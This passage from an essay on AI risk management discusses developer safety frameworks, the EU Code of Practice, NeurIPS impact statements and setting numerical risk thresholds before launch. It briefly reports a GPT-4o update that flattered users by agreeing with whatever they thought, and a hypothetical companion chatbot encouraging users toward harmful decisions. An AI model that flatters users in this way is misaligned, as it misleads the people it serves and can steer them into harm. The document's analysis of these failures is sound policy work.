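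Revisions can remove commitments as well as add them. In April 2025, less than two weeks before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a new version of its framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Keeping that category probably wouldn't have caught the problem with the update, because persuasion tests measure whether a model can change people's minds, and GPT-4o was agreeing with whatever users already thought.

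### Known methods that developers don't use

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led by researchers at Oxford, helps explain the low scores. It lists unsolved problems at each stage of risk management and sorts them by cause. Some remain unsolved because experts don't yet agree on what to do, some because the usual methods don't suit frontier AI, and some because people know what to do and aren't doing it.

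The last of these explains one of the biggest gaps in the frameworks. Developers look closely at what a model can do and how it tends to behave, but less closely at how people will get access to it, what other systems it will connect to and how people will interact with it. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a shortcoming in implementation. They think developers could already look for harms from these sources with existing methods.

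One such method is the hazard and operability study, which engineers use in industries such as chemicals. They take a feature of a system, such as the pressure in a pipe, and combine it with each word on a fixed list, such as "no", "more" and "less". For each combination, they ask what could cause it and what would follow. The makers of the companion chatbot could take "agreement with the user" as the feature. "More agreement than intended" describes what went wrong with GPT-4o, and the makers would have to say what might cause it, which leads fairly directly to the thumbs-up score.

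Unknown risks are harder to find. Ziosi and colleagues think existing techniques work poorly for complicated interactions because engineers developed them for systems with clear limits and predictable behavior. Incident databases don't solve this problem, since they only record past events. Developers can use scenario analysis to look further ahead, but they often assess a model long before other companies have built the products that will cause many of its harms.

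The view that developers get many warnings but seldom act on them seems right about harms from ordinary use, and less so about harms with no precedent. The review isn't fully independent support for SaferAI's findings, because two of SaferAI's authors also worked on it.

### What the European Union asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for something close to structured foresight. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models.

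Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a company follows a structured process to identify systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the public or the European market as a whole. It must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, then decide which are systemic. The Code's examples include public mental health, so a company could hardly argue that emotional dependence on a chatbot is out of scope.

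Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for every systemic risk the company identifies. The company then has to gather information that doesn't come from testing the model. The Code's suggestions include incident data, forecasts, expert panels and consultations with the people a model may affect. These are among the methods foresight advocates recommend.

The Code leaves a lot to the company's judgment. It calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, so one company might write a paragraph about manipulation while another spends a week with psychologists and former users. A company also doesn't need a scenario for a risk on its list if it decides that the risk isn't systemic.

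OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the AI Act.

The public knows little about how well the signatories comply. The European Commission could not enforce these parts of the Act until August 2026. Companies send their frameworks and their reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office, but under the Code they generally need to publish no more than summaries. Outsiders therefore usually can't check whether a company wrote a serious scenario, let alone whether it changed a product as a result.

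Companies have at least produced new documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices line up with the Code and with a California law on frontier AI. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently, to manage the most serious risks. Having two frameworks could work well if the company's own rules are stricter than the law. It could also mean that OpenAI describes scenarios in one document and makes decisions using the other.

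### What happened when a conference required foresight

In 2020, NeurIPS required submissions to include a social impact statement. The organizers reported that about 9% of submissions had none, and that a typical statement was about 100 words long. Boyarskaya and colleagues found some of the statements evasive or promotional.

The organizers also set up an ethics review. Of more than 9,000 submissions, 13 had strong technical reviews but raised ethical concerns, and the organizers sent those to specialist reviewers. The organizers rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on the condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly.

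The required statements seem to have changed little by themselves. Papers changed when a reviewer spotted a problem and the organizers could refuse to publish. Some statements may have helped reviewers notice a problem, and some authors may have chosen different projects afterward, but nobody could tell from the papers. There were only thirteen cases among thousands of papers, which could mean that most of the research was harmless or that reviewers weren't looking very hard.

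In 2021 the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist. One item was whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. A checklist is quicker to complete and easier to enforce, but it is also easier to fill in without thinking.

### Agreeing on a response in advance

If the weak point is the decision, a company can make part of it before it has a finished model and a launch date. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company with a complete framework states how much harm it will accept, sets its thresholds and safeguards to match, and commits to pausing if the safeguards fall short.

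Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable. The twelve AI companies all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

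The companion chatbot's makers could work backward from such a limit. Suppose they have a million users and decide that flattery may lead to serious harm for at most 10 of them a year. They estimate that 10,000 users a year will ask about a decision that could badly hurt them, and that one in 20 of those the chatbot wrongly encourages will be harmed as a result. To stay within the limit, the chatbot can wrongly encourage at most 200 of the 10,000, or 2%.

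That lets the company set a rule, a year before launch, that it will delay the launch if the chatbot encourages the dangerous choice in more than 2% of test conversations. The inputs are guesses, but people can argue about each one while nobody's bonus depends on the answer.

The company also has to decide in advance how many test conversations to run. If it runs 100, a chatbot with a true rate of 4%, twice the limit, would pass about 23% of the time. With 1,000 conversations, that chance falls below one in 1,000.

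Rules like this can fail if a company sets the wrong threshold because it knew too little at the time, as Collingridge would expect. The company should be free to change the threshold when it learns more, but it should publish the reason and make the change before it sees the model's test results. Ziosi and colleagues mention a method from climate planning that could help. Planners test their options against many possible futures and prefer one that works reasonably well in most of them.

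A company can also abandon the rule when following it would hurt its business. From the start, OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that critics objected to, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic also cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. The argument has some force, because a careful company that stops may lose its customers to a careless one. But if every developer reserves the right to follow the least careful, their promises are weakest under intense competition, when they matter most.

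Shared rules would reduce that pressure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for common safety standards among developers, including limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Until such standards exist, a company can at least choose who may waive its own rules. A waiver is harder to get from a board committee with no responsibility for sales than from the manager whose product is late.

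### The objection that required foresight becomes paperwork

Many engineers would expect a foresight requirement to produce long documents that nobody reads. The NeurIPS statements are good evidence for this, as are the mostly empty risk sections in the model cards Rao and colleagues examined.

Legal risk can encourage developers to write vague warnings, which are nearly useless to the people designing a product. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to "consider appropriate measures" faces much less risk than one that promises to stop at a fixed threshold, such as 2%. Lawyers may also worry that a list of specific harms will be used in court as evidence that the company knew about them.

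The safety documents that OpenAI wants developers to produce during training could also become a formality. OpenAI's guidelines for these documents, published the day news broke that GPT-6.1 Astra had been cancelled, include guidance on investigating model misbehavior. Such a document could stop a dangerous training run if someone has the authority to reject it, but otherwise staff will learn to write documents that get approved.

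The paperwork objection is strongest against rules that reward length or completeness. A regulator could instead ask for much less writing and more evidence of decisions. For each serious harm, a company might have to describe the harm in one sentence, then list the test or observation that would reveal it, the response the company has agreed to and the person responsible. Once a year, an auditor could pick ten entries at random and ask what the company had changed because of them. Some warnings are wrong, so some entries should lead to no change, but it would be a bad sign if none of the ten had led to one.

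A legislature could reduce the legal risk of naming a harm early by giving companies some protection if they act on it, while leaving them fully liable if they do nothing. Without that protection, the safest advice a company's lawyers can give is not to hold foresight workshops.
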